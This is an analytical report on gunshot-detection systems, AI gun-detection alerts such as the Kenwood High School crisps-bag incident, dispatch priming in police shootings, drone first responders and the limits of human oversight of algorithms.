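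The figures measure how often a dispatch turns up something the police can use. This is the better guide to whether the trips are worth officers' time, since a firework and a real shot that left no trace both give officers nothing to find. A low success rate may also be normal for any report of gunfire. In Kansas City, Piza found that police were 15 per cent more likely to class an incident as "unfounded" when it came from ShotSpotter's area than when it came from a call to 911, the American emergency number. If police could not confirm 40 of every 100 calls, for instance, they would fail to confirm 46 of every 100 alerts. That difference is noticeable but much smaller than the figure of one in nine might suggest.

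Supporters say the alerts matter because most people who hear gunfire don't report it. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a 2016 Brookings study, which estimated that about 12 per cent of gunfire in Washington and Oakland led to a 911 call. But that study used ShotSpotter's own detections to count the gunfire. If some of those detections were fireworks, the study overcounted gunfire, and the true share is higher than 12 per cent.

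Detroit's police chief gives a very different figure, writing in the Detroit Free Press' *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026) that 24.5 per cent of alerts in 2025 had no corresponding 911 call. The cities may differ, or they may have matched calls to alerts in different ways. Either way, the police may learn nothing new from many alerts. Police Foundation researchers in Wilmington could not determine whether the extra alerts there were unreported gunfire, false alarms or both.

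ShotSpotter also routinely failed to detect shootings within its Chicago coverage area, according to an analysis that Type Investigations (2024) published with South Side Weekly.

### What 93 seconds can buy

In Kansas City, alerts came on average 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire, a lead that could save somebody who is bleeding heavily. Piza reports that the earlier alerts cut nearly 12 per cent from the combined time for police and an ambulance to respond and for the victim to reach hospital. Officers in Kansas City and Chicago also stopped their cars closer to the reported gunfire when answering an alert.

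The benefit could be larger when nobody calls 911, because otherwise no one would come. Peter Chico, a Chicago alderman and former police officer, made this argument in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). It is the strongest argument for the system, and the 93-second average doesn't capture this benefit because it covers only gunfire that somebody also reported.

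Chicago police figures are more favourable but harder to interpret. According to WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024), officers took an average of 8 minutes and 6 seconds to respond to an alert with no 911 call, more than two minutes faster than when an alert came with one. The reason for the difference is unclear. The two kinds of incident may have happened at different times or places, or the clock may have started at a different point. South Side Weekly, which obtained the same police report, found that officers responding to alerts without a 911 call, the group with the faster response times, were far less likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest.

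Faster arrival has had mixed results. Piza and his colleagues found that police recovered more guns in both cities and collected more ballistic evidence in Kansas City. But police did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city, and the number of people shot did not fall.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab produced a more hopeful estimate by comparing shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the system. According to SoundThinking's summary, the share of gunshot victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower where there were sensors, against an overall death rate of 17 per cent. If that difference applied to all 2,124 shootings in those areas in 2023, it would amount to about 85 lives saved a year.

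The researchers put the chance of such a benefit at roughly three in four and published the estimate in a newspaper opinion piece. That is well short of the usual standard for a research finding. WTTW News also notes that Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, so any benefit had to come from the police arriving first. Still, a city shouldn't ignore a plausible chance of saving 85 people a year, and a full published analysis would be more useful than another argument about how many alerts were false.

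### The people waiting for another patrol car

An officer searching for shell casings cannot answer another call. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) studied the effect on Chicago 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. After police began using ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer, officers reached the scene 13 per cent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 per cent. The abstract of the 2024 draft puts the dispatch delay at 23 per cent but otherwise gives the same figures.

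The draft focuses on Priority 1 calls, which may involve an immediate threat to life, injury or major damage to property. Dispatchers took about five minutes on average to send somebody to these calls, and officers took about 13 minutes to arrive. The delays were therefore roughly one minute before dispatch and one minute and 40 seconds by the time of arrival. Only 3 per cent of the calls ended in an arrest, so a 9 per cent fall in arrests means about one fewer arrest for every 370 calls.

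The city introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts on different dates between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares used these staggered dates to separate the system's effect from other influences on response times. Suppose dispatch takes five minutes in each of two districts. One gets sensors, and its average rises to six and a half minutes. The other has no sensors yet, and its average rises to five and a half. The half-minute increase in both districts presumably has a citywide cause, such as a shortage of officers. The extra minute in the district with sensors is the estimated effect of ShotSpotter. Because the 12 districts joined at different times, the researchers could combine many such comparisons, and a temporary problem, such as one bad summer, was unlikely to explain them all.

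The method assumes that response times in both groups of districts would have followed similar trends without the sensors. The draft shows no sign of diverging trends in the year before the sensors arrived, which supports this assumption. Chicago was also opening new police data centres in many of the same districts, with an average gap of 73 days between a centre's opening and ShotSpotter's arrival, but accounting for the centres did not change the result.

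The result failed one check, becoming inconsistent when the researchers left out the ten districts that never had ShotSpotter and compared only the districts that got it earlier with those that got it later. All 12 districts with ShotSpotter got it within about a year and a half, and the delays took several months to appear, so this comparison may have had too little time to detect them. Still, the failed check means the finding depends on comparing Chicago's more violent districts with its less violent ones. Violence began to rise in 2020, which could have slowed the police more in the districts with sensors. The result held when the researchers left out 2020, though the data still included 2021 and 2022.

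The arrival figures are also weaker than the dispatch figures. Every call in the data had a dispatch time, but about 45 per cent had no arrival time, probably because officers had not reported reaching the scene. In July 2026, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) reported that the police department had still not audited its response-time data for completeness. This affects every claim about how quickly Chicago's police arrive, including those in ShotSpotter's favour.

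City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) questions whether there were enough alerts to cause much delay. In 2024 the department received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls.

A small addition to the workload can cause a large delay if officers are already busy. In the simplest queueing model, with a single server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to the share of time the server is busy divided by the share it is free. That ratio is 4 when the server is busy 80 per cent of the time and about 4.9 at 83 per cent, so the average wait is 22 per cent longer. A police district has many cars, so the numbers would differ, but waits also rise steeply as spare capacity runs out.

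Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. The draft estimates that Chicago's roughly 70 alerts a day took up 75 hours of officers' time, because each took about 20 minutes and drew three or four officers. That is about six hours a day in each district with sensors, or less than 3 per cent of the 231 officer-hours that the most thinly staffed district in the data had on its leanest day. For so little extra work to delay dispatch by a fifth, the department must have had almost no spare officers when the alerts came in. The results do suggest this, since delays were greater on days with fewer officers and at hours with more alerts. It is easier to believe that the alerts delayed dispatch than that they delayed it by exactly this much.

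SoundThinking replies to criticism about response times by citing six studies in which police got to gunfire faster. These studies do not contradict Topper and Ferrazares, because a system can speed up the response to gunfire while slowing the response to everything else.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects might compare. An average Chicago district had about 73 Priority 1 dispatches a day, and a district with sensors had about six alerts. If each alert gave the police a 93-second head start, as in Kansas City, the total gain would be about nine minutes a day. If each Priority 1 caller waited 100 seconds longer, the total loss would be about two hours a day. This calculation combines figures from two cities, leaves out any benefit from detecting gunfire that nobody reports, and weights every minute equally, although a minute matters more to someone with a gunshot wound than to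 most callers. But some of those callers were also in danger. According to the draft, police took nearly a minute longer to set off for medical emergencies, where ambulance crews may have to wait for officers if the scene is unsafe.

### Two studies of Detroit

Detroit installed ShotSpotter in some neighbourhoods in March 2021 and in others from October 2022. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, by Davis et al. in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, compares the two groups during the period when only the first had sensors. The system increased gunshot-related calls for service by 322 per cent, but did not significantly change police travel time or the share of cases solved.

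The finding on travel time does not refute the Chicago study, because travel time starts when an officer sets off. More than half of the delay in Chicago came earlier, while callers waited for a dispatcher to find a free officer. The Detroit researchers also found 10.4 per cent fewer urgent calls about matters other than gunfire, which could have hidden some of the extra strain.

Davis et al. conclude too confidently that the technology reduces violent crime in Detroit. They found a 6.5 per cent fall in violent crime and an 8.5 per cent rise in non-violent crime, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In a study that tests several outcomes, one or two results of that strength could easily be due to chance.

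A separate team, including the mathematician Tian An Wong and the criminologist Divya Ramjee, obtained police records of what happened after 5,853 alerts in Detroit's first deployment. Their study was still under peer review when they described it to The Conversation. Officers recovered at least one gun after 798 alerts, or about 14 per cent, but the records show an arrest after only two. That seems too few given how often police found guns, and many arrests were probably in records that nobody had linked to the alerts. Chicago's Inspector General had a similar problem when matching alerts to stops.

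*ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, nevertheless uses the two arrests as evidence that the system failed. Wong himself said that arrests should not be the measure of success. The police chief has given two totals for arrests from ShotSpotter in 2025, 78 and 256, and the department did not explain the difference when The Conversation asked.

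Wong's team also found that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47 per cent where the sensors went in, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. The Ford School puts the fall at 42.1 per cent and attributes it to people no longer reporting gunfire. If people do rely on the sensors instead of calling, the police lose useful information, because a caller can say that someone is lying in the road or that the noise was a firework.

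In Pittsburgh, 911 calls fell by half after the city introduced ShotSpotter. SoundThinking, the company that makes the system, presents this as proof that ShotSpotter is now the only source of warning for half the gunfire that people used to report. But people may have stopped calling because they knew about the sensors, in which case ShotSpotter caused the drop in reports that the company credits it with making up for. Calls may also have fallen because there was less gunfire.

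### After Chicago switched it off

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the contract, and the alerts stopped in September 2024. In 2026 the sociologist Rob Vargas published UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, which examines how quickly police then responded to Priority 1 calls. He left out calls about gunshots because, as he told WTTW News, police data did not always distinguish them from ShotSpotter alerts. The project now gives two comparisons by police beat, the small areas that make up a district:

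| Comparison | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes faster | 2.0 minutes faster | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes |

The widely reported 4.2-minute improvement is a poor measure of the effect of removing ShotSpotter. Places that had never had sensors saw nearly half as much improvement. SoundThinking and City Journal both also pointed out that the six-month comparison is between a spring and summer with the system and an autumn and winter without it, when there are fewer calls.

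SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, wrote that an honest comparison with the same season a year earlier would show almost no effect. The project's year-on-year figures show a difference of 1.26 minutes, which is smaller than the headline figure but not close to zero. The difference is about as long as the delay Topper and Ferrazares found when the system arrived.

The company's monthly breakdown fits neither side's explanation. In April, May and June 2024, police took between 1.3 and 1.8 minutes longer to respond in beats with sensors than in other beats. In July and August the gap disappeared, although the sensors were still on. If ShotSpotter alerts were causing the delay, it should have continued through those months. The company blames summer crime, but then July and August should have been among the worst months. Something else must have affected response times, and the project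 has not identified it.

Leaving out gunshot calls was reasonable for studying what happens to other callers, but the analysis therefore cannot show whether gunshot victims now wait longer. The choice of comparison is a more serious weakness, because the beats with sensors were more violent and homicides there fell by about 32 per cent, which would have freed officers even if the sensors had stayed. Murders were also falling across the country, so the decline is not evidence that removing ShotSpotter made the city safer.

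Vargas told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time on "wild goose chases". He was more careful when he testified to aldermen in June, saying, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*.

Clark's company has a commercial interest in this argument, and part of its published reply still carries the label "For internal and PR agency use". In November 2026, CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reported that the companies shortlisted for a new city contract, including ShotSpotter's maker, would get a chance to test their systems. Clark's criticism about the seasons was still right, and the company's commercial interest does not make the others wrong.

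Political pressure to bring gunshot detection back to Chicago is strong. More than 72 per cent of voters supported it in a non-binding referendum, and on 18 November the City Council voted 43 to 7 to demand a new contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The council's vote was largely symbolic, and Mayor Johnson intends to finish the tests first.

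Tests could settle questions that remain open after years of argument. The city asked suppliers for 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody can check that figure against police reports, because finding no evidence of a shooting does not prove that an alert was false. Staged gunfire at known times and places would show how often a system misses a shot, and staged fireworks would show how often it mistakes them for gunfire. To measure whether alerts make other callers wait longer, the city could switch the system on in a random order of districts and record every response time. The city would also need to own the data. Under the old contract, SoundThinking owned the sensor data, so the city could not independently check the company's claims.

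### Checking before sending

Police have had a similar problem with burglar alarms for decades. A motion sensor may not distinguish a burglar from a cat, and owners mistype their codes. Some American police departments have responded by sending nobody to an ordinary burglar alarm until a guard, a witness or a camera has confirmed signs of a break-in. Panic buttons are generally an exception, because a person has to press them. The owner or the alarm company has to arrange the check, so the burden of false alarms falls mainly on the people who chose to install the alarm.

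That policy is harder to apply to gunfire, because a street corner has no keyholder to call. If Kansas City's police had waited for a 911 call to confirm each alert, they would have lost the whole 93-second head start. If Detroit's police had done so in 2025, they would have ignored about a quarter of their alerts. Delay is also more dangerous, because someone with a gunshot wound could die during an extra half-hour's wait, while a burglary victim has usually lost only property.

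But a city could send officers to every alert and reserve top priority for some. An alert could keep top priority if there was also a 911 call, a nearby camera showed someone on the ground, or the company's reviewer heard several guns. An alert about a single bang, with no call, could wait behind people who had phoned for urgent help and move up if a call came in. Some victims whom nobody had reported would wait longer, which is a serious drawback. Under Chicago's rules, though, an unconfirmed bang had the same priority as a phone call describing a break-in by an armed man, and police found evidence of a gun offence only one time in nine when they responded to such a bang.

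### When software takes the call

Emergency call centres use AI mostly for tasks other than deciding whom to dispatch. Software can transcribe or translate calls live, and some American centres use a voice assistant to answer their non-emergency line, where people report noisy parties and stolen bicycles. Software that answers emergency calls, sets their priority and sends a patrol car without human approval is still better treated as a forecast than as an established service.

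Unlike a microphone on a lamp post, a voice assistant can ask whether the caller saw a gun or whether anyone is hurt. It could still add to the police workload if its designers made it cautious and it sent officers whenever an answer was doubtful. A call centre that tests one should therefore measure how long every caller waits for an officer, including those who never speak to the assistant, because in Chicago people phoning about something other than gunfire appear to have waited longer.

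## How an alert can make an armed encounter more dangerous

Officers who respond to a report of a gun start preparing for violence before they have seen anyone. That preparation may save their lives if the report is true, but if it is false, they arrive ready for violence and meet someone who has no idea why the police have come. Researchers call this dispatch priming, meaning that what officers hear on the way affects what they expect, see and do.

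An automated alert is likely to prime officers strongly because it conveys so little doubt. Someone who phones about a teenager with a gun can say that it might be a toy, and the call-taker can ask how close the caller is. A gun detector labels an object as a gun, and the people who pass the alert on may drop whatever uncertainty remains. After the false alarm at Kenwood High School, the principal wrote to parents that the alert concerned someone who "may have been in possession of a weapon", according to the letter in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*. The report that the first officer to arrive was responding to left out the "may" and described "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

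Mentioning a gun also raises the priority of a call, so officers set off sooner and have less time to plan, and more of them go. Extra officers can make an encounter safer, because one can talk while another watches, but each of them is armed and could misread a movement. If six officers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 6 per cent. The real chances are not independent, because the officers have all heard the same report and react to one another.

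### One phone, three radio messages

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, measured the effect of a dispatcher's message in an experiment published in 2019. More than 300 serving officers took part, using laser guns in front of a large video screen. The university describes the set-up in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). Every officer heard a recorded call describing a possible trespasser. Taylor randomly assigned the officers to hear either nothing more or one of two updates. On the screen, they then saw a man who fitted the description quickly pull a phone from his pocket.

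| Update after the basic call | Officers who shot the man |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

Because Taylor assigned the officers at random, differences in their experience or temperament are unlikely to explain these results. If the groups were of similar size, each had about a hundred officers, and chance would very rarely produce a gap of 34 percentage points between the first two groups.

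Of the officers who had heard no mention of a weapon, 28 per cent still shot a man holding a phone. A false report of a gun therefore adds to a danger that already exists when somebody moves suddenly in front of the police.

Taylor attributes the higher figure to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what does not. He rejects the simpler explanation that officers always put their own safety first, because hearing about a phone cut the share who fired from 28 to 6 per cent. If safety always came first, it should have made little difference. The officers relied heavily on what they had heard, so whether it helped or misled them depended on its accuracy.

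The real share of false gun reports that end in a shooting must be far lower than 62 per cent. Officers facing a screen know that nobody can die, and the man in Taylor's video always reached quickly into his pocket, which many people confronted by police would not do.

The experiment also did not test automated alerts or corrections. The officers heard a person's voice, and nobody told them that software had spotted the gun. Officers who knew that the software was often wrong might discount its alerts, while a photograph and a confidence score might make others trust it more. No group heard about a gun and then heard a correction, and the value of cancelling an alert depends on whether officers can stop expecting a gun once they have been told about one. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with alerts attributed to software and with corrections.

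### Why a warning can help and harm

A second experiment tested both true and false warnings. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), tested 51 police officers and 102 students on a computer. Participants saw photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, a message gave the man's race and sex, and half the time it also said he was armed. That warning was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew it could be wrong.

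The researchers treat the decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A person starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for shooting and one for not shooting, and takes in imperfect information until they reach one. For example, "don't shoot" could be at 0 and "shoot" at 100, with someone starting at 50. If a glimpse of a dark object adds 40 points, they reach 90 and keep looking. If a warning has already moved their starting point to 65, the same glimpse takes them past 100 and they fire.

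A warning might also make the glimpse itself seem more threatening. More time should help in both cases. In earlier work by the same team, people who had longer to respond gathered more evidence before deciding. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time, where the situation allows.

These were the error rates for officers and students together:

| What the man held | Type of error | After a warning that he was armed | With no weapon information |
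|---|---|---|---|
| A handgun | Not shooting | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| A harmless object | Shooting | 20.2% | 14.7% |

The warning made participants better at responding to armed men and worse at responding to unarmed ones. Officers made fewer mistakes than students overall, but there was no sign that a false warning affected them less.

In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a false warning raised the rate of mistaken shootings by only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 34 in Taylor's. Several differences could explain the gap. Johnson and colleagues showed still photographs with the object already in view, told participants that the warnings were fallible, and gave them feedback on their decisions. Only 25 per cent of the men shown without any mention of a weapon were armed, so the absence of a warning was not quite neutral either. Taylor's experiment, which used a moving figure, is probably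 closer to a real encounter, though neither experiment measures how large the effect is on a street.

The table helps explain why the share of true alerts matters so much. Suppose officers receive 100 warnings and make errors at these rates. If 75 warnings are true, the warnings prevent between four and five failures to shoot an armed man and cause between one and two shootings of an unarmed one. If only one is true, they prevent almost no failures and cause more than five mistaken shootings. If both errors count equally, the warnings do more harm than good when fewer than about 47 per cent are true. The exact figure means little outside a laboratory, partly because officers who kept receiving false warnings would learn to ignore all warnings, including the true ones.

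Police officers have killed people after other people passed them wrong or incomplete information. In November 2014, police in Cleveland responded to a report of someone pointing a gun at people near some swings. An officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice had been playing with an airsoft pistol, which fires plastic pellets. The caller had said that the gun was probably fake, but the message to the officers left this out. Police also killed John Crawford, who was holding a replica, after they received a report of a real gun.

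Using a Guardian database of police shootings, Johnson and colleagues estimate that in 55 per cent of cases officers had information about whether the person was armed. Such messages are therefore a normal part of these encounters, but the estimate does not show that they caused the shootings, since people whom callers describe as armed often are. Some callers apparently exaggerate to get a faster response, which a machine will not do, but a camera might not distinguish a replica from a real pistol any better than a frightened passer-by.

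### Kenwood High School, from 7:04 to 7:23

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood. The times of the main events come from Baltimore County Public Schools, which reviewed the incident with the county police. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) adds details from the students' lawsuit, whose allegations no court has yet ruled on.

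| Time (pm) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 | The four students are waiting outside after practice | Lawsuit |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's gun-detection system sends an alert for review | School system |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety review the alert and cancel it | School system |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | School system |
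| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | School system |

At least six police cars came, according to the lawsuit, or about eight, according to Allen. Allen said in an interview that he wondered whether he was about to die as a gun was pointed at him (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The lawsuit says officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, while CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says they detained four and searched one.

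CBS also puts the cancellation after the search. That is probably a mistake, because the school system's timeline and the principal's letter both put it before the police were called. Staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The order matters because if they had cancelled it only after the search, the lesson would be that checking takes too long.

According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and approved the alert before forwarding it. The district's reviewers, who made the second human check, recognised a bag of crisps and corrected the mistake within two minutes.

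The picture was 19 minutes old when the police arrived. Officers found the empty bag on the ground, so Allen was no longer holding the object that had caused the alarm. His empty hands would not have shown that he was unarmed, because a person can put a gun in a pocket or a bag. The officers therefore could not check an alert about a single earlier moment by looking at the scene.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave the alert a confidence score of 90 per cent, but such a score is not the chance that somebody has a gun. The state's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County had required staff to notify the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. The share of alerts that correctly showed a gun may be higher, because some may have shown one that posed no threat, such as a police officer's. Still, a patrol officer who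 heard "90 per cent" would probably be badly misled about the risk.

### Why the cancellation did not reach the officers

The principal received the alert as a text message. She followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image on her phone. The inspector general found that a person zooming in like this could miss the text announcing the cancellation. According to the Banner, the principal told investigators she had tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

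In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer instead says that she overrode the cancellation, which suggests that she knew about it. The inspector general's account fits better with how the messages worked, though a court may hear evidence that changes this.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Sending an alert to more people makes a quick response to a real gun more likely, but it also makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. If each of the 15 had a 5 per cent chance of missing it, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one did. Most people who missed it would not call the police, but one call is enough to bring officers to the scene. The inspector general sensibly recommended reviewing how many people receive these alerts.

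According to the lawsuit, the principal then sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to other police. A screenshot doesn't update, whereas a live link could have shown "cancelled" to anyone who opened it later. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a related finding by the inspector general that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

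A cancellation therefore has to reach people the system's designers never expected to receive the alert. A dispatcher could phone the district's safety office before sending officers to a gun-detection alert, or while they are on their way. At Kenwood, four minutes passed between the principal's report and the dispatch, and another two before the first officer arrived. In a call of less than a minute, the dispatcher could have learned that the district had cancelled the alert a quarter of an hour earlier.

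Baltimore County chose to rely mainly on training and reminders. It says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". That is a hard rule to follow for a principal who has just received a picture that seems to show an armed student outside her school. The early message is useful because in a real attack she could use those two minutes to lock the doors. But it should be prominently marked as under review, and she needs a telephone number that somebody will answer.

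Looking at the picture sooner could also have helped. Body-camera footage shows officers examining it after they had handcuffed Allen, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The lawsuit alleges that officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students argues that people let AI replace their judgement.

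That criticism is a little hard on officers who had about two minutes to drive to a school where someone might be armed. A dispatcher at a desk could have studied the photograph more easily. The county police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. That may be fair to the officers in the patrol cars, but it is a weaker defence of the department, since ten of its people had received the alert and one of its officers had helped to cancel it.

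The case also raised a question about race, because all four students are Black. The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased, noting that it does not use race or gender. That is limited reassurance, because software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it detects objects less reliably against darker skin. Comparing its error rates across racial groups would show whether it does.

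Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students. Testing the software cannot answer that, because the question is about a person's decision to call the police. The shooting experiment by Johnson and colleagues cannot answer it either, because its participants were deciding whether to press a button after the report had already been made. The experiment found no sign that a man's race affected errors when participants received information about him in advance.

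The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* refers to another reported false alert from Omnilert the following month, at Parkville High School. The alert reportedly led the school to relocate students. Moving people away from a possible gun is disruptive, but it is much easier to undo than an armed stop, and nobody has to decide which student is dangerous.

### When alerts give a place a reputation

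Repeated alerts can also prime officers. Chicago's Inspector General found that frequent gunshot alerts in an area had changed how some officers saw and dealt with people there. Some officers cited the frequency of alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down.

An officer can reasonably be more careful where people often fire guns, but the number of alerts is a poor measure of how often they do if many of the alerts are fireworks. The number also depends on where the city has put its microphones. An officer might therefore expect danger from a man walking home in a neighbourhood with sensors, even on a night when the system had detected nothing.

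Cancelling an individual alert does little about this. Officers would also need to know how often alerts from that area had led to evidence of a shooting. Across Chicago, police found evidence of a gun offence after only about one dispatch in nine. An officer who remembers many alerts but has no record of how they turned out could easily overestimate the danger.

### Sending a drone ahead of the officers

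Better information can also calm an encounter. In Dallas, police pilots monitor incoming emergency calls and send drones from docks on the roofs of eight fire stations. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes a call reporting an angry man waving a gun in the street. The pilot saw that the man had a phone in one hand and nothing in the other, and told the officers driving there. The officers turned off their lights and sirens and prepared for a slower approach.

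This is much like the message that reduced shootings to 6 per cent in Taylor's experiment, except that the Dallas officers had already heard about a gun. The correction probably helped, because it came before they arrived and from a colleague who could see the man at that moment. The drone also provided current information, which a photograph from 19 minutes earlier cannot do.

A drone can also reduce the number of officers needed. When a man threatened to jump from a parking garage, a pilot found him with a thermal camera. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the programme, told Police1 that the police needed two cars instead of the 15 they might have used to search the building.

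Graves says drone pilots provide information and do not make decisions. That describes their authority accurately but understates their influence, given how much a few words changed the behaviour of Taylor's officers. A pilot who mistook a phone for a gun could do more harm than a caller who made the same mistake, because officers have more reason to trust a colleague with a camera. It would be safer for pilots to describe what they can see, such as a dark object in the man's right hand, and to call it a gun only when they are sure.

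There is little evidence yet on whether such drones reduce the use of force. The Dallas programme, which has this as one of its aims, began on 20 May 2026 and had flown 2,083 missions when Police1 described it, or about 27 a day. Its pilots respond to nearly every vehicle collision within range, so the total does not show how many flights involved people who might be armed, or whether the drones made force less likely.

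To judge the effect of drones fairly, researchers could take weapons reports from within range of a drone dock and compare those made when a drone was free with those made when it was already out on another call. Simply comparing calls that had a drone with calls that did not would be misleading, because pilots choose where to fly and may favour the more serious incidents. Police shootings are too rare for one city to learn much from them quickly, so researchers could instead count how often officers pointed guns at people, or handcuffed someone and then let them go.

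The main objection to these programmes is surveillance. A drone flying straight to a call passes over the homes and gardens of people who have nothing to do with the call, and people who live near a dock will have more flights overhead. Apart from collisions, the pilots choose most calls by experience and intuition, so residents cannot easily predict what will bring a police camera to their street. During one tactical operation, a pilot flew low enough to see through a window what was happening inside a building. This may have helped the officers outside, but it also shows how much the equipment can reveal.

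This objection is strongest where filming does least for safety. A few minutes of filming seems justified if it shows that a man is holding a phone before armed officers reach him, but that does not justify filming a noisy party. A city could require a written reason for each launch, keep the camera off until the drone is close to the scene, and quickly delete footage not needed as evidence. It should be particularly cautious about launching drones automatically in response to gunshot alerts. Where most alerts lead to no evidence of a crime, drones would film the neighbourhoods with microphones much more often, with little benefit.

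The officers at Kenwood needed to know that three people had already examined the picture and cancelled the alert, which a dispatcher could have found out by telephone. A drone might not have prevented the stop. It might have shown four teenagers waiting with nothing in their hands, but it could not have ruled out a gun in a sports bag.

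## When a human check works and when it does not

Almost every system described so far puts a person between the machine's output and any action based on it. In Queensland, reviewers rejected about 95 per cent of the cases that software flagged, and in Baltimore County, safety staff took two minutes to see that a supposed gun was a bag of crisps. Durham's custody officers, by contrast, often followed their risk tool. All three arrangements would satisfy a law that required only a human decision.

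### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop treating human oversight requirements as a safeguard. Many policies allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Of the 41 policy documents he collected, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines meaningful involvement precisely. An agency can get round a ban on fully automatic decisions by having an official click "approve" on everything.

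His central premise is that people oversee algorithms badly. One reason is automation bias, which produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An officer in Mannheim whose monitor stays dark until software detects a fight might miss a robbery the software was never trained to recognise. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a man who looks nothing like the watchlist photograph.

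People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's recommendations doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) similarly think that in law enforcement the officer and the task matter as well as the explanation.

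Green thinks the human check is inherently difficult. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, even though judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

If human oversight works poorly, requiring it leaves most of the harm in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some of them. The court's condition therefore did not settle whether the score was good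 enough to use.

Requiring a human check also provides someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the technology companies blamed the operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have done better, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

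He would require an agency to show first, in writing, that the algorithm suits the decision, but he doesn't propose removing the human reviewer. The algorithm should have a larger role when it is more trustworthy and the decision needs less discretion. A speed camera with a well-tested sensor could run largely by itself, while police should not use a poorly tested tool for judging who looks dangerous.

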